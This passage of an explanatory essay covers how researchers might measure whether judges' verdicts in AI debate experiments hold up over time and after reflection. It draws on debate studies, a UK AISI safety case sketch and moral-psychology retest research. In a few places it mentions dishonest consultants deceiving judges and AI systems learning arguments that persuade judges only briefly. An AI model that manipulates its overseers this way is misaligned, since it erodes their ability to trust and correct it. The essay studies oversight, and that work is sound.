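# Measuring whether verdicts in AI debates hold up over time and after reflection

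## What verdict stability is and why debate researchers might measure it

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems in which two of them argue for opposite answers to a question and a judge, either a person or another AI model, decides which is right. Verdict stability is the degree to which the judge gives the same answer when someone repeats the question, after a month has passed, or after the judge has read or thought more about it. Researchers usually score debates against an answer key, and a verdict that matches the key needs no further test. But many questions that people might want a very capable AI system to help with, such as what a government should do about a housing shortage, have no answer key. Whether the verdict lasts is one of the few things anyone can observe about debates on those questions.

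### How a debate works

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 to address scalable oversight, the problem of how people can supervise AI systems that know more or can do more than they can. Developers train current systems partly on human ratings of their answers. Once a system is more capable than its raters, they may reward answers that only look right. In a debate, a second system of equal ability looks for faults in the first system's arguments, so the judge only has to recognise a flaw when the opponent points it out.

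*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) illustrates this with a debate about where to go on holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, the second replies that an expedited service takes two weeks, and the first has nothing to add, so Bali wins. The traveller could not have listed every consideration for and against both places, but can follow this one exchange. If the debaters are good at predicting which lines of argument would succeed, the exchange they chose is also evidence about the ones they passed over. Irving and Askell hypothesise that when the debaters argue as well as possible, the argument most convincing to a human will lead to true and useful answers.

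Quanta Magazine describes the first experiment, a toy one in which two models saw a picture of the number 5. One argued that it was a 5 and the other that it was a 6, and they took turns revealing pixels to a weaker judge. Later experiments used text. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) let the debaters read a passage that the judge could not see and gave them a tool for presenting verified quotes from it. The judge then answered a reading comprehension question based on the debate.

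Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which one AI argues for an assigned answer and nobody argues against it. The assigned answer may be wrong, so consultancy shows how well a judge does with a single persuasive adviser who may be dishonest. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) found that judges were right 84% of the time after debates between humans and 74% after human consultancy. Dishonest human consultants deceived them in 40% of cases. With the AI debaters of that time, judges were right 78% of the time after debate and 80% after consultancy, and the researchers could not detect a difference. They needed to know the right answers to calculate these percentages.

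### Questions without an answer key

Developers would like to use debate on problems where there is no other source of truth, because where one exists they can train a system on it directly. But without one, they can't measure whether the debate reached the correct answer. Irving and Askell recognized this problem early and proposed starting in areas where the experimenters know the answer and the judge does not, then working up to value-laden questions.

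One question of that later kind is whether a city should ban private cars from its centre. Part of it is factual, such as how much traffic would move to the surrounding streets. Part is strategic, since the result depends on how shops, commuters and neighbouring towns respond. Another part depends on how much weight to give clean air against shopkeepers' income. Later events may settle the first two parts, at least roughly, but they will not reveal the correct weights. In feedback to Khan and colleagues, 81% of the 16 human judges who replied said they mostly relied on quotes. A quote can settle what a traffic survey found, but not how much the finding matters.

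A researcher assessing such verdicts therefore looks for a substitute for accuracy. One possible substitute is how often judges side with a debater, which Khan and colleagues use to measure persuasiveness and which requires no answer key. But debaters are competing for the judges' approval, so a high approval rate cannot show that the judges were right. Irving and Askell suggest identifying good judges by comparing their verdicts with those of other judges, known experts, or people who had more time to think. Measuring verdict stability is similar to the last of these comparisons, but it compares a judge's verdict with the same judge's later verdict.

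Irving and Askell say that experimenters still need a source of truth to find out whether any such filter works. The same should hold for stability, so before anyone relies on it for the car ban, it would be reasonable to check whether stable verdicts are more often correct on questions with known answers.

### Why reflection matters

The case for caring about a judge's later verdict rests on a view about what AI systems should aim at. Irving and Askell describe human values as roughly whatever causes people to choose one option over another, "suitably corrected by reflection" and allowing for differences between groups. They do not expect people's direct answers to meet that standard, since people have biases, lack specialist knowledge and have limited time to reason. So they imagine a person who has learned to avoid those biases, has access to all the world's knowledge and can think for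 as long as necessary. Alignment, the task of making AI systems reliably do what people want, could then mean giving the answer this person would give. Philosophers call the end point of this kind of reflection reflective equilibrium.

On this view, a verdict given minutes after a debate is an estimate of the verdict the same judge would give under much better conditions. If an evening's reading is enough to overturn it, the estimate was probably poor. This matters in practice because developers may use verdicts to train AI systems. The system learns from the judge's original verdict, and a retraction the following week doesn't affect training unless someone collects it. A system trained on verdicts that judges soon regret would learn to produce arguments that persuade judges only briefly.

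Irving and Askell doubt that reflective equilibrium is well defined for actual humans, whose moral judgments come from a messy mixture of processes in which reasoning plays a limited part. They also expect some disagreement to persist after any amount of reflection, so two judges could hold opposite but perfectly stable verdicts on the car ban. When a question depends on disagreement between people, they suggest that an AI system choose an action that is reasonable either way, or return the question to humans for more deliberation. Unstable verdicts could plausibly trigger the same fallback, which is a less demanding use of the measure than certifying a verdict as correct.

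A second reason to study judges comes from a safety case sketch based on debate, which researchers at UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, published in 2025. A safety case is a structured argument that a particular system is safe in a particular setting. This one depends on several assumptions, including "good human input", meaning that the judgments people give, or that a model gives in imitation of them, reward correct answers reliably enough across the questions judges face. UK AISI expects this assumption to be one of the hardest parts of the argument to establish.

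The institute's researchers expect random errors to average out over the course of training, so they are concerned with systematic ones, such as those that occur when a claim plays on a bias most judges share. This makes stability hard to use as a sign of quality, because a judge who falls for the same emotional appeal every time gives stable verdicts but does more damage than one who wavers at random. Stability is informative about systematic error only when something happens between the two verdicts that could expose the error. For questions that nobody can verify, UK AISI proposes checking whether human judgments look roughly reasonable or show known biases. Verdicts that judges abandon after further reading would be a similar warning sign.

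The requirement applies to the car ban only by analogy, because the sketch covers research questions inside an AI company and excludes value judgements. UK AISI also uses "stability" for a different property, that small changes in the probabilities fed into a debate's underlying computation do not alter its outcome.

### Four kinds of stability

Suppose a judge reads a debate about the car ban on Monday and decides in favour, with 70% confidence. At least four different observations could lead a researcher to call that verdict stable.

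The quickest check is to ask again the same afternoon. A retest puts the same question to the same judge without new information, and the repeat agreement is the share of verdicts that are the same both times. If the judge now opposes the ban, which is a reversal, there is probably an ordinary explanation, such as a lapse of attention, a guess, or a view so close to the middle that either answer would do. An unchanged answer is weak evidence too, since the judge may simply remember the first one.

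A retest a month later reduces that problem but creates others. The judge has probably forgotten much of the debate, and the city may have been in the news. A reversal could mean that the debate's effect wore off and the judge drifted back to an earlier opinion, or that something happened in the meantime to justify a change. An unchanged verdict is also ambiguous, because a judge who favoured the ban before the debate may still favour it for reasons the debate never touched. To learn how much the debate contributed, a researcher needs a control group that did not see it. The durability of the debate's effect is how much of it remains after the delay, measured against that group.

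The researcher can also give the judge something to read between the two verdicts, such as the city's traffic counts and a survey of shopkeepers. A planned step like this, which gives the judge a chance to find reasons to change the verdict, is called a reflection probe. The survival rate is the share of verdicts that stay the same after the probe. Keeping a verdict is not good in itself. If the judge supported the ban because a debater promised a large fall in traffic, and counts from a trial closure show no fall, the judge has ignored the evidence if they keep the verdict without finding another reason for it.

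The probe can also be thought or discussion. The judge might write out the best case against the ban, or talk it over with other people, and notice that nobody in the debate mentioned disabled drivers. The evidence is the same as on Monday, but the judge has weighed it differently. Discussion adds a complication, because people sometimes change their answers to fit in with a group.

These observations can easily conflict. Our judge might support the ban twice on Monday and again a month later, then drop it after seeing the traffic counts. Another judge might change verdicts from one hour to the next but settle firmly on one after writing out the arguments. Reporting only that "verdicts were stable" is not enough, because readers need to know whether the verdicts held over time, after new evidence or after reflection.

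### Reliability and validity

Two terms from measurement theory help distinguish these cases. Reliability means getting the same result on repetition, and validity means measuring what one intends to measure.

Verdicts must be somewhat reliable to measure anything, but even perfect reliability doesn't make them a valid measure of which side had the better case. A judge who always sides with whichever debater speaks first will give the same verdict each time he sees the same transcript, but his verdicts don't measure the quality of the arguments, and swapping the order of the speakers would reverse every one. To guard against this kind of bias, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) prepared each debate in both orders. If a judge instead tosses a coin on a question with two answers, he will agree with himself half the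 time, and his verdicts will be neither reliable nor valid.

A judge can reach a correct verdict without judging well. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had reviewers examine the reasoning behind AI judges' verdicts. For the weakest pairing of models, the reviewers classed between 30% and 75% of the correct rejections of wrong answers as lucky, because the judge had not done the work needed to justify them. The car ban question has no correct answer, so the reasons behind a verdict matter even more to a researcher.

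### What debate experiments record now

Most debate experiments that track changes of mind take one verdict before the debate and one straight after it. This pattern dates back to at least 2019, when Irving and Askell published sample instructions in which judges report how confident they were before reading and at the end. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had people judge claims about COVID-19 as true or false and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. After a debate or a consultancy, people did the same again and added a written justification. Each task took about 11 minutes, so the two verdicts were only minutes apart.

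Carro and colleagues used much the same sequence for claims about science and technology, in experiments with 507 participants. Some of these judges then discussed the question in small groups for 3 to 10 minutes and gave a third verdict. This was the closest thing to a reflection probe in the two studies, though it took place within a single session. Both teams had an answer key, so they could count a change from wrong to right as an improvement and a change from right to wrong as harm, whereas a reversal on the car ban could not be classified this way.

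*Supporting Perspective Acquisition and Opinion Formation on Societal Issues* (2026) applies the before-and-after design to questions with no answer key. Six people watched AI-generated debates, staged as Japanese rap battles, on 20 social questions. Participants' stances changed in 63 of the 120 responses, usually to a neighbouring point on the scale, and complete reversals were rare. The researchers interpret this as thoughtful reconsideration, which it may be, but people also move a point on such scales for no particular reason. A single before-and-after comparison cannot distinguish between these explanations or show whether the new stance outlasted the session.

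As of October 2026, no published AI debate experiment appears to have re-contacted its judges days or weeks later. Neither Rahman and colleagues nor Carro and colleagues describe any later contact in the main text of their papers. Practical obstacles are unlikely to be the reason, since both teams recruited through Prolific, an online panel whose members researchers can invite back, and *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) re-contacted people a month after they had discussed politics with a single AI. For now, evidence on how debate verdicts might hold up must come largely from research on moral psychology, AI persuasion, public deliberation and the testing of language models as judges, and it applies to debate only by inference.

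## Deciding what a stable verdict is meant to show

### The argument from stability to quality

A researcher who reports stable verdicts usually wants readers to conclude that the judges decided well. The argument for that conclusion has four steps:

1. A good judge decides according to the reasons for and against each answer.
2. Those reasons have not changed between the two occasions.
3. A good judge will therefore give the same verdict on both.
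4. A judge who gives the same verdict on both is therefore likely to be a good one.

Most people seem to accept something like this for moral questions, at least in expecting good judges to give the same verdict again. Paul Rehren and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who published a study of changing moral judgments in 2022, note that people appear to expect more stability from moral judgments than from tastes. We don't ask a friend to explain wanting tea on Monday and coffee on Tuesday, but we do expect to hear what changed if the friend calls the car ban unjust on Monday and just on Tuesday.

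The final step doesn't follow, because it reverses a conditional. A working thermometer in a room at constant temperature gives the same reading twice, but so does a broken one whose needle has stuck. A judge who reverses her verdict must have misjudged the reasons at least once if they were the same on both occasions and clearly favoured one answer. But if she thought of a new objection overnight, she has a reason she lacked the day before, and her reversal may be an improvement.

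A repeated verdict can still be evidence of good judgment, but how strong that evidence is depends on how often bad judges repeat their verdicts. Suppose half of a panel are careful judges who repeat their verdicts 95% of the time, and the other half toss coins, so they repeat theirs 50% of the time. The probability that a verdict came from a careful judge rises from 50% to about 66% if the verdict is repeated. If the coin-tossers are replaced with people who always side with the debater who sounds more confident, those people repeat every verdict when they reread the same transcript, so a repeated verdict lowers the probability from 50% to about 49%. UK AISI worries mainly about systematic errors, so the second panel is closer to the case that matters for training AI systems.

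### What reversals imply about accuracy

Suppose that every question has two possible answers, one of them right, and that judges answer each question twice. Let d be the fraction of verdicts that reverse. Each reversed pair contains one wrong verdict. The other pairs may be entirely right, so average accuracy over the two occasions is at most

1 − d/2.

If 18 verdicts in 100 reverse, d is 0.18. At least 18 of the 200 initial and later verdicts are then wrong, so average accuracy cannot exceed 91%. A researcher can calculate this limit without knowing the correct answers or why anyone changed their verdict.

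The limit applies to the two rounds combined. Even if every unchanged verdict is right, the first round could be 82% accurate and the second 100%, or the other way round. Developers who train a system on first-round verdicts need to know the first round's accuracy, which can't be worked out from the reversal rate alone.

Stability does not guarantee any minimum accuracy. If both verdicts in all 82 unchanged pairs were wrong, the only right verdicts would be the 18 in the reversed pairs, and accuracy would be 9% (18 of 200 verdicts). If no verdicts reversed, accuracy could be anywhere from 0 to 100%.

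*Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication* (Fischman, 2014) examines the same problem in courts, where scholars disagree about which decisions are correct. Fischman imagines a court whose two judges decide every case wrongly and in the same way. When a third judge joins who decides every case correctly, the court becomes less consistent and more accurate. A single debate judge could likewise become more accurate by changing his verdicts. If he was wrong about every question at first and right about half of them after further reading, he would have reversed half his verdicts, and a researcher who measured only stability would count that against him.

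Calculating d requires both verdicts from each judge on each question, because totals don't show how many judges reversed their verdicts. If half of the judges favour the car ban on Monday and half favour it a month later, anywhere from none to all of them may have changed their minds. Fischman gives an example from the US Supreme Court's 2000–2009 terms, when Justice Thomas voted in the liberal direction 29% of the time and Justice Ginsburg 62%. Based on those totals alone, they could have disagreed in anywhere from 33% to 91% of cases. Their individual votes show that they disagreed in 41%.

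### One agreement rate, two accuracies

To estimate accuracy from repeat agreement, a researcher has to add assumptions. The simplest are that the judge has the same probability p of being right on every question, and that errors on the two occasions are independent, meaning that a mistake the first time makes a mistake the second time no more likely. The verdicts agree when both are right, which has probability p², or when both are wrong, which has probability (1 − p)². Expected repeat agreement is therefore

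p² + (1 − p)².

A judge who is right 90% of the time will agree with herself 82% of the time, because she will be right twice 81% of the time and wrong twice 1% of the time. A judge who is right 10% of the time has the same agreement rate, with those two figures swapped, so we can't tell from the agreement rate alone which judge is accurate.

*Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts* (Spencer, 2006) develops a more general version for American criminal trials. In two studies, presiding judges reported how they would have decided the cases that juries heard. Judge and jury agreed in 80% of cases in the first study, from the 1950s, and 77% in the second, from 2000–2001. Spencer took the higher solution, which puts jury accuracy at 89% and 87%. He thinks these figures are probably too high, provided that judges are on average at least as accurate as juries and that the two do not tend to err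 on different cases.

Choosing the higher solution for juries means assuming that they do better than a coin toss, which most people would grant. The assumption is less safe for debates on contested questions. If the wrong side often has the more appealing case, a skilled debater may mislead most judges. Researchers study debates partly to find out whether that happens.

Independence is also doubtful. Spencer points out that judge and jury hear the same evidence and face some of the same community pressures and biases. The estimate of jury accuracy falls from 87% to 82% if this dependence accounts for 6.5 percentage points of the 77% agreement, and to 76% if it accounts for 13.7 points.

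In a retest the dependence is likely to be greater, because the same person gives both verdicts and may remember the first. For example, a judge might be right 95% of the time on four-fifths of the questions, but only 5% of the time on the rest, where he falls for a familiar emotional appeal. He would give the same verdict twice on 90.5% of all questions. The higher solution to the formula would then give an accuracy of 95%, although his true accuracy is 77%.

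Research on human judgment has a standard way of describing what the retest misses. Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021) discuss a formula for pattern noise, the variation that comes from a judge's own way of responding to different cases:

(pattern noise)² = (stable pattern noise)² + (occasion noise)².

The stable part of pattern noise reflects how the judge consistently weighs the considerations in a case, and occasion noise is the remaining inconsistency. If the stable part is 4 points on a rating scale and occasion noise is 3, pattern noise is 5, because the two add as squares. A retest detects only the occasion noise. A judge who eliminated it would still have pattern noise of 4.

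### When there may be no right answer

The arithmetic so far assumes that every question has a single right answer. If some questions don't, a verdict can be reversed without either verdict being wrong. Fischman calls a legal question indeterminate when the law does not require a single result, and he shows that the lowest possible error rate falls as the share of such questions rises. The same applies to a retest. If 10 of the 100 questions are indeterminate, up to 10 of the 18 reversals may involve no error, and the minimum number of wrong verdicts drops from 18 to 8. If 18 or more are indeterminate, the reversals don't prove that anyone made a mistake.

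Fischman gives the example of a court whose seven judges would rule in the positive direction in 10%, 20%, 25%, 30%, 35%, 50% and 60% of the same cases. Suppose they decide equal numbers of cases. By his formulas, if every case has a right answer, at least 13% of their decisions are wrong. If none of their decisions is wrong, at least half of the cases have no single right answer. Both descriptions fit the same rates, so a researcher who wants to count errors must first decide which questions have a single right answer.

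It also helps to decide what "correct" means. Spencer distinguishes two senses for juries. In the procedural sense, a verdict is correct if the jury properly applied the legal standard to the evidence, so acquitting a guilty defendant can be correct when the evidence is weak. In the "omniscient" sense, the correct verdict is the one an impartial, rational observer with perfect information would reach.

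Researchers could assess either whether a debate verdict follows from the transcript or whether an informed observer would agree with it. A judge may weigh the transcript properly and support the car ban because one side's traffic figures went unanswered, even though a survey that neither debater mentioned would have changed her mind. Asking her again with the same transcript can show only whether she weighs it consistently. Giving her the survey comes closer to showing what an informed observer would think.

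### Considered judgments and idealised advisers

Philosophers have used figures like this observer to explain what could make a moral judgment trustworthy when nobody can check it. John Rawls gave an influential account in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951). He began with competent judges, people of at least normal intelligence who know the relevant facts, are willing to reconsider their opinions and can imagine other people's interests as if they were their own. He defined competence by these traits, not by the judges' verdicts. Otherwise he would have been testing moral principles against the opinions of people chosen because they already accepted those principles.

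Rawls then set seven conditions for a considered judgment, and stability is only one of them. The judge must have nothing to fear from the verdict and nothing personal to gain. The case must be a real conflict of interests. The judge must have looked carefully into the facts, and everyone concerned must have had a fair chance to state their side. The judge must also feel certain, and must not reach the judgment by consciously applying ethical principles. A shopkeeper in the city centre could oppose the car ban ten times in a row, and his verdict would still not be a considered judgment, because he has an interest in the outcome.

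Rawls's idea of stability also required competent judges to agree with one another on similar cases, at different times and places. He thought it unreasonable to be confident in a judgment that competent people dispute. If one judge repeats a verdict on a retest, that meets only a small part of this requirement.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971) Rawls gave a fuller account of how considered judgments and general principles should fit together. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, a person reaches reflective equilibrium by adjusting both until they agree. Suppose a supporter of the car ban accepts the principle that a city may restrict driving whenever this prevents more harm than it causes. She notices that the principle could also justify banning disabled drivers' cars, which she thinks is unfair. She can amend the principle or change her judgment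 about disabled drivers. In the wide version of the method, which Rawls favoured, she also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant work in psychology and economics.

A view that someone has reached in this way should be stable until a new consideration disturbs it. But someone who has never compared the ban with any principle can give the same verdict just as consistently. A repeated verdict is therefore weak evidence of reflective equilibrium unless the researcher knows that the person has done some reflection.

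On idealised-adviser accounts, a good verdict is the one that a better-informed and more careful version of the judge would recommend. The ideal reasoner whom Irving and Askell imagine is one such adviser. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists the ideal observers of David Hume and Adam Smith among devices that can help someone choose principles in reflective equilibrium.

If the adviser's verdict is the standard, a verdict that survives further reading has some evidence in its favour, because the reading has brought the judge's knowledge a little closer to the adviser's. But a little more knowledge can also mislead. A judge who reads only the survey of shopkeepers may drop a verdict that the fully informed adviser would keep.

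Another reference article, also called *Reflective Equilibrium*, describes Rawls's method as starting by dropping judgments that are unstable over time or held with little confidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports an objection to the confidence requirement. Someone with far-right commitments may feel a weak pull towards equality, and excluding that hesitant judgment would remove something that might have corrected their other judgments. Discarding unstable debate verdicts before reflection begins carries the same risk, since a judge's wavering second thoughts may be better than her settled first ones.

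A more basic objection, from the philosopher Richard Brandt, is that nobody has shown that the beliefs people start with are credible. A person could make them perfectly consistent and still end up with a fiction. Defenders reply that wide reflection exposes the starting beliefs to every relevant argument, and that a view formed this way is usually more credible than one based on a few cases. Knight, in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, adds that no moral principle follows from morally neutral facts, so justifying one requires some appeal to human judgment. These replies are reasonable defenses of the ideal method, but they give less support to a debate judge who has read two more articles, because she hasn't seen most of the relevant arguments.

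### Disagreeing with oneself

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue that reversals without reasons undermine moral judgments even when nobody can say which judgment is right. Two incompatible judgments about the same act in the same circumstances cannot both be correct. Such judgments can also come from two people, whom philosophers call epistemic peers if they are equally able and equally well informed. Cosker-Rowland's *The epistemology of moral disagreement* (2017) discusses the conciliatory view, which holds that people who learn that a peer disagrees with them must revise their judgment.

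According to Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, a person who reverses her judgment for no reason disagrees with an earlier self who had the same abilities and information, so she has no ground for dismissing that self as incompetent. Unless she has an independent way to tell which judgment is correct, she should trust neither. If she was 70% confident in favour of a car ban on Monday and 70% confident against it on Tuesday, giving the two judgments equal weight leaves her at 50%. The argument applies only to changes made without reasons, but in their study of moral dilemmas they found little evidence that reasons explained most of the changes.

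Fritz and McPherson observe in *Moral Steadfastness and Metaethics* that in many cases it is natural to think a rational person would keep a moral judgment that others dispute, without losing much confidence in it. This is less help to someone who has reversed her own judgment, because she must first decide which of the two to keep.

A better reply is to question whether the two selves are peers. Fakhri (2021) argues in *How to Stand Your Ground in the Face of Moral Disagreement* that people should assess their reasons for regarding the other party as a peer. A judge can apply the same test to her earlier self. If she was exhausted on Monday, she has grounds to prefer Tuesday's verdict. If she has since read the traffic counts, her later self is better informed. After a month she may have forgotten half the debate, in which case her earlier self was better placed to judge it. The self-disagreement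 argument is therefore strongest when the judge reverses her verdict within a short interval, having been alert and read the same transcript both times.

One person reaching the same verdict twice is much weaker support for it than two people reaching it after reasoning separately, because the one person carries their earlier prejudices into the second judgment.

### Several end points, or none

Reflection need not lead everyone, or even the same person each time, to the same conclusion. Rawls accepted that the end point may depend on the judgments someone starts with and on how their reflection proceeds. One judge might read the traffic counts first, conclude that cities should put health before convenience, and later decide that the shopkeepers should be compensated for their losses. Had she read the shopkeepers' survey first, she might have concluded that a city should not take away people's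 livelihoods, and then looked for other ways to clean the air. Either verdict could hold up under all further reading.

The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a 2015 study in which the order and wording of cases affected professional philosophers' judgments, and neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effect. A verdict that survives a reflection probe may therefore still depend on the order in which the material was read. *The Argument From Moral Disagreement* also expresses doubt that reflective equilibrium would bring people to agree.

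Defenders of the method have several replies. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon suggests returning to the point where two lines of reflection diverged and asking which choice was better. If neither line of reflection contains a fault, the two conclusions may be equally justified, which he regards as pluralism rather than a failure of objectivity. Knight argues that there could be moral facts even if people's equilibria drift over time. Someone who learns about order effects can also take them into account when reflecting.

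These replies support the method more than they support any particular verdict. If judges who read the same material in different orders all settle in favour of the car ban, the order is unlikely to explain their verdict. But if each judge settles firmly on the answer favoured in the first article they read, the stability of their verdicts is not a reason to adopt either answer.

A wise judge may also never settle on a verdict. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites François Schroeter's view that reflection can usefully make vague moral ideas more precise even if it reaches no "stable resting point". Suppose a judge has studied the car ban carefully and thinks the two sides are evenly matched. If an experiment forces her to choose, she may as well toss a coin, so she will repeat her earlier verdict about 50% of the time. A ranking by stability would place her below a partisan who ignores half of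 the arguments and gives the same verdict every time.

The forced choice is part of the problem. If judges can answer "undecided" or state their confidence, the careful judge can report 50% both times, and the researcher will see that her view was stable. If she has to pick a side, Rawls's account suggests how to treat her verdicts. He preferred to begin with cases that were not especially difficult, and he did not count a judgment as considered when competent people kept changing it or could not decide. He did not base moral principles on such judgments, but he did not conclude that the people who made them were incompetent. A researcher could likewise decline to rely on this judge's verdict about the car ban and still trust her on other questions.

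## Finding out how often people change their answers anyway

The earlier example of 18 reversals in 100 verdicts was invented, but real figures are close to it. When researchers ask people the same moral question a week apart and tell them nothing new in between, a noticeable minority switch sides. Debate researchers need to know how large that minority is, because some judges would have changed their verdicts regardless of the debate. Because there are no retests of debate judges, the figures below come from moral psychology, political surveys and text labelling.

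### The same dilemmas a week later

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong gave people six sacrificial dilemmas, in which someone can cause one person's death to save five others. Participants rated each act from 1 (definitely should do it) through 4 (neither) to 7 (definitely should not). Six to eight days later they rated the same acts again, with the characters' names changed to make the stories harder to recognise. The analysis covers 288 people, almost all from the UK, and 241 of them also completed a third round after another six to eight days.

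Between the first two rounds, 49% of ratings changed, by an average of 1.9 points. About half of these changes stayed on one side of the scale, but 14% of all ratings crossed the midpoint. The share of these reversals ranged from 8% to 20% depending on the dilemma. The average reversal was 3.6 points, compared with 2 points for a move from 3 to 5. Another 6% of ratings moved onto the midpoint and 5% moved off it.

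In the study of AI-generated rap battles, 53% of stances changed, but Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's participants changed almost as large a share of their ratings without seeing any debate. The comparison is loose, since the scales differ and the rap battle participants answered again within one session. It still shows why a count of changed stances means little without a control group.

The reversals were spread fairly widely among participants. If everyone had the same 14% chance of reversing on each dilemma, about 40% would reverse on none of the six. The actual figure was 46%, so a small group of erratic people cannot account for most of the changes.

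### Did people have reasons for changing?

A reversal is less worrying if the person thought of a better argument during the week. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong looked for signs of this, first by checking whether the changes lasted. The odds of reversing a rating between the second and third rounds were nearly five times as high for people who had already reversed it between the first two. A second reversal takes someone back to the side they started on, so this looks more like wavering than a considered change of mind.

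This doesn't mean that most changes were temporary. If 10% of the people who had kept their side then reversed in the third round, five times the odds would mean that about 35% of the earlier reversers did so again. The other 65% would have kept their new answer or moved to the midpoint. Some of them may have had good reasons, and others may not have wavered a second time.

Participants' own accounts give little support to the idea that they had reasons for most changes. Nearly half said they had thought about a dilemma or discussed it with someone outside the study, but only 16% of the sample said that this had changed their mind about any dilemma. That group made 19% of the reversals between the first two rounds, hardly more than their share of the sample. Questionnaires measuring open-mindedness and enjoyment of thinking, and a test of reflective reasoning, were also poor predictors of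 who would change their answers. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong acknowledge that people are not always good at reporting why they changed an answer, so this evidence can't rule out reasons that participants had forgotten or never put into words.

Alternatively, the survey may have caused the changes. People may not take an online trolley problem very seriously, and their judgments about real decisions could be steadier. But the instability does not seem limited to trolley problems. *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020) compared sacrificial dilemmas with items from two general questionnaires about morality and found similar stability on three measures.

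### Kidney patients and close calls

Two answers from each person can't show whether someone wavers all the time or slipped once. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs of patients, six of which appeared in every session with their layout rearranged. The researchers recruited 30 people for the first study and 82 for the second, but many dropped out, and the results are based on the 19 and 52 who gave at least half of the requested answers.

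Some of the repeated pairs were easy. In one, the first patient stood to gain 20 years of life and had two elderly dependents, while the second stood to gain 5 years, and 99% of answers favoured the first. In a harder pair, the first patient stood to gain 25 years and had two elderly dependents. The second stood to gain 20 years, had one dependent, had waited two years longer and would be able to work more hours. There, 63% of answers favoured the first.

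In the second study, people departed from their usual choice 1% of the time or less on the easy pairs and 12% to 14% of the time on the hard ones. In the first study, they did so 10% of the time on the only pair that divided people as much as intended. The abstract gives a range of 10% to 18% for controversial cases across the two studies. Only 5 of the 52 people in the second study were perfectly consistent on all six pairs.

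These percentages are not reversal rates. Boerstler and colleagues counted how often each person made whichever choice that person made more often, so the score can't fall below 50%. Someone who tossed a coin in all ten sessions would score about 62% on average. To compare the results with a retest, we need the chance that two answers from the same person differ. If someone makes their usual choice with probability s, that chance is

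2s(1 − s).

A person who makes their usual choice 86% of the time has a 24% chance of giving two different answers when asked twice. The average across participants is lower because many of them always gave the same answer. For the three hard pairs, the reported means and standard deviations imply that two answers from the same person differed roughly 17% to 20% of the time, which is near the top of the range for the trolley-type dilemmas.

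Carelessness doesn't explain the difference between easy and hard pairs well. In the second study, people had to confirm each choice in a window, and they went back less than 2% of the time. They also took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice. For one hard pair, these answers took 13.7 seconds on average and the others took 9.1 seconds. The amount of information doesn't explain the difference either, because one easy pair differed on all five features, as the hard pairs did.

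People changed their answers more often when the choice was close by their own priorities. Boerstler and colleagues used each person's choices to estimate how much weight they gave to features such as years gained and time on the waiting list, then calculated a score for each patient. On the hard pairs, the gap between the two patients' scores had a rank correlation of 0.54 with stability. This is only a correlation, and the weights came from the same participants' choices, but it fits the longer response times. It also suggests that some wavering is harmless indifference, although the choice still matters to the patient who doesn't get the kidney.

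The researchers also fitted a statistical model to each session to predict the person's choice for every possible pair of patients. In the second study, models from two sessions with the same person agreed on 80% of pairs on average, and models from different people agreed on 73%. Some of this disagreement comes from fitting each model to only 60 answers, since even models of a simulated person who followed one fixed rule agreed just 89% of the time. Even allowing for that, people seem to have weighed the patients somewhat differently from one day to the next.

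### Why overall scores look steadier

Psychologists often report stability as a correlation, which is 1 if people keep the same relative positions and 0 if their earlier answers do not help predict their later ones. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found an average correlation of 0.66 across their six dilemmas. But a correlation does not show how many people switched sides. If everyone moved two points towards approving of the act, the correlation would be 1 even if many people crossed the midpoint.

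The problem is greater when researchers combine several answers before calculating the correlation. In a 2017 study, Erik Helzer and colleagues asked people to say yes or no to five acts in sacrificial dilemmas, then repeated the questions at least eight days later. They also found a correlation of 0.66, which they described as highly consistent, but they calculated it from each person's average answers on the two occasions. A person's average stays the same if as many answers change from yes to no as from no to yes, so it can hide reversals, just as the total for a panel of judges can.

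Averages are steadier because chance errors in different answers partly cancel. Suppose half of the variation in single answers comes from a lasting tendency that affects every question equally, and the other half is chance. The correlation between two single answers to the same question is then 0.5. In an average of five answers, the variation due to chance shrinks to a fifth, from 0.5 to 0.1, and the correlation rises to

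0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1) ≈ 0.83.

Under the same assumptions, a correlation of 0.66 for an average of five answers corresponds to about 0.28 for a single answer. Real dilemmas are not interchangeable, so the true single-answer correlation for Helzer's participants was probably higher, but it could still have been well below 0.66.

In a study published in 2022, Dillon Luke and Bertram Gawronski left a month between sessions. They too studied general tendencies, using people's answers to many dilemmas to estimate how sensitive each person was to consequences and to moral norms, and how strongly the person preferred to do nothing. These estimates are useful to a psychologist who wants to know whether someone generally leans towards utilitarian answers, but less useful for judging debates. A developer who trains an AI system on the verdict about the car ban needs to know whether that verdict would come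 out the same way again.

### Labelling the same texts twice

Annotation, the labelling of texts for AI training or research, is in some ways closer to judging a debate. An annotator reads a passage and applies a loosely defined standard to it, often with no correct answer to check against. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026), 25 people identified techniques of social influence, such as flattery, in written dialogues. Each annotator labelled 30 dialogues, then about 175 others over two weeks, and then the original 30 again from scratch.

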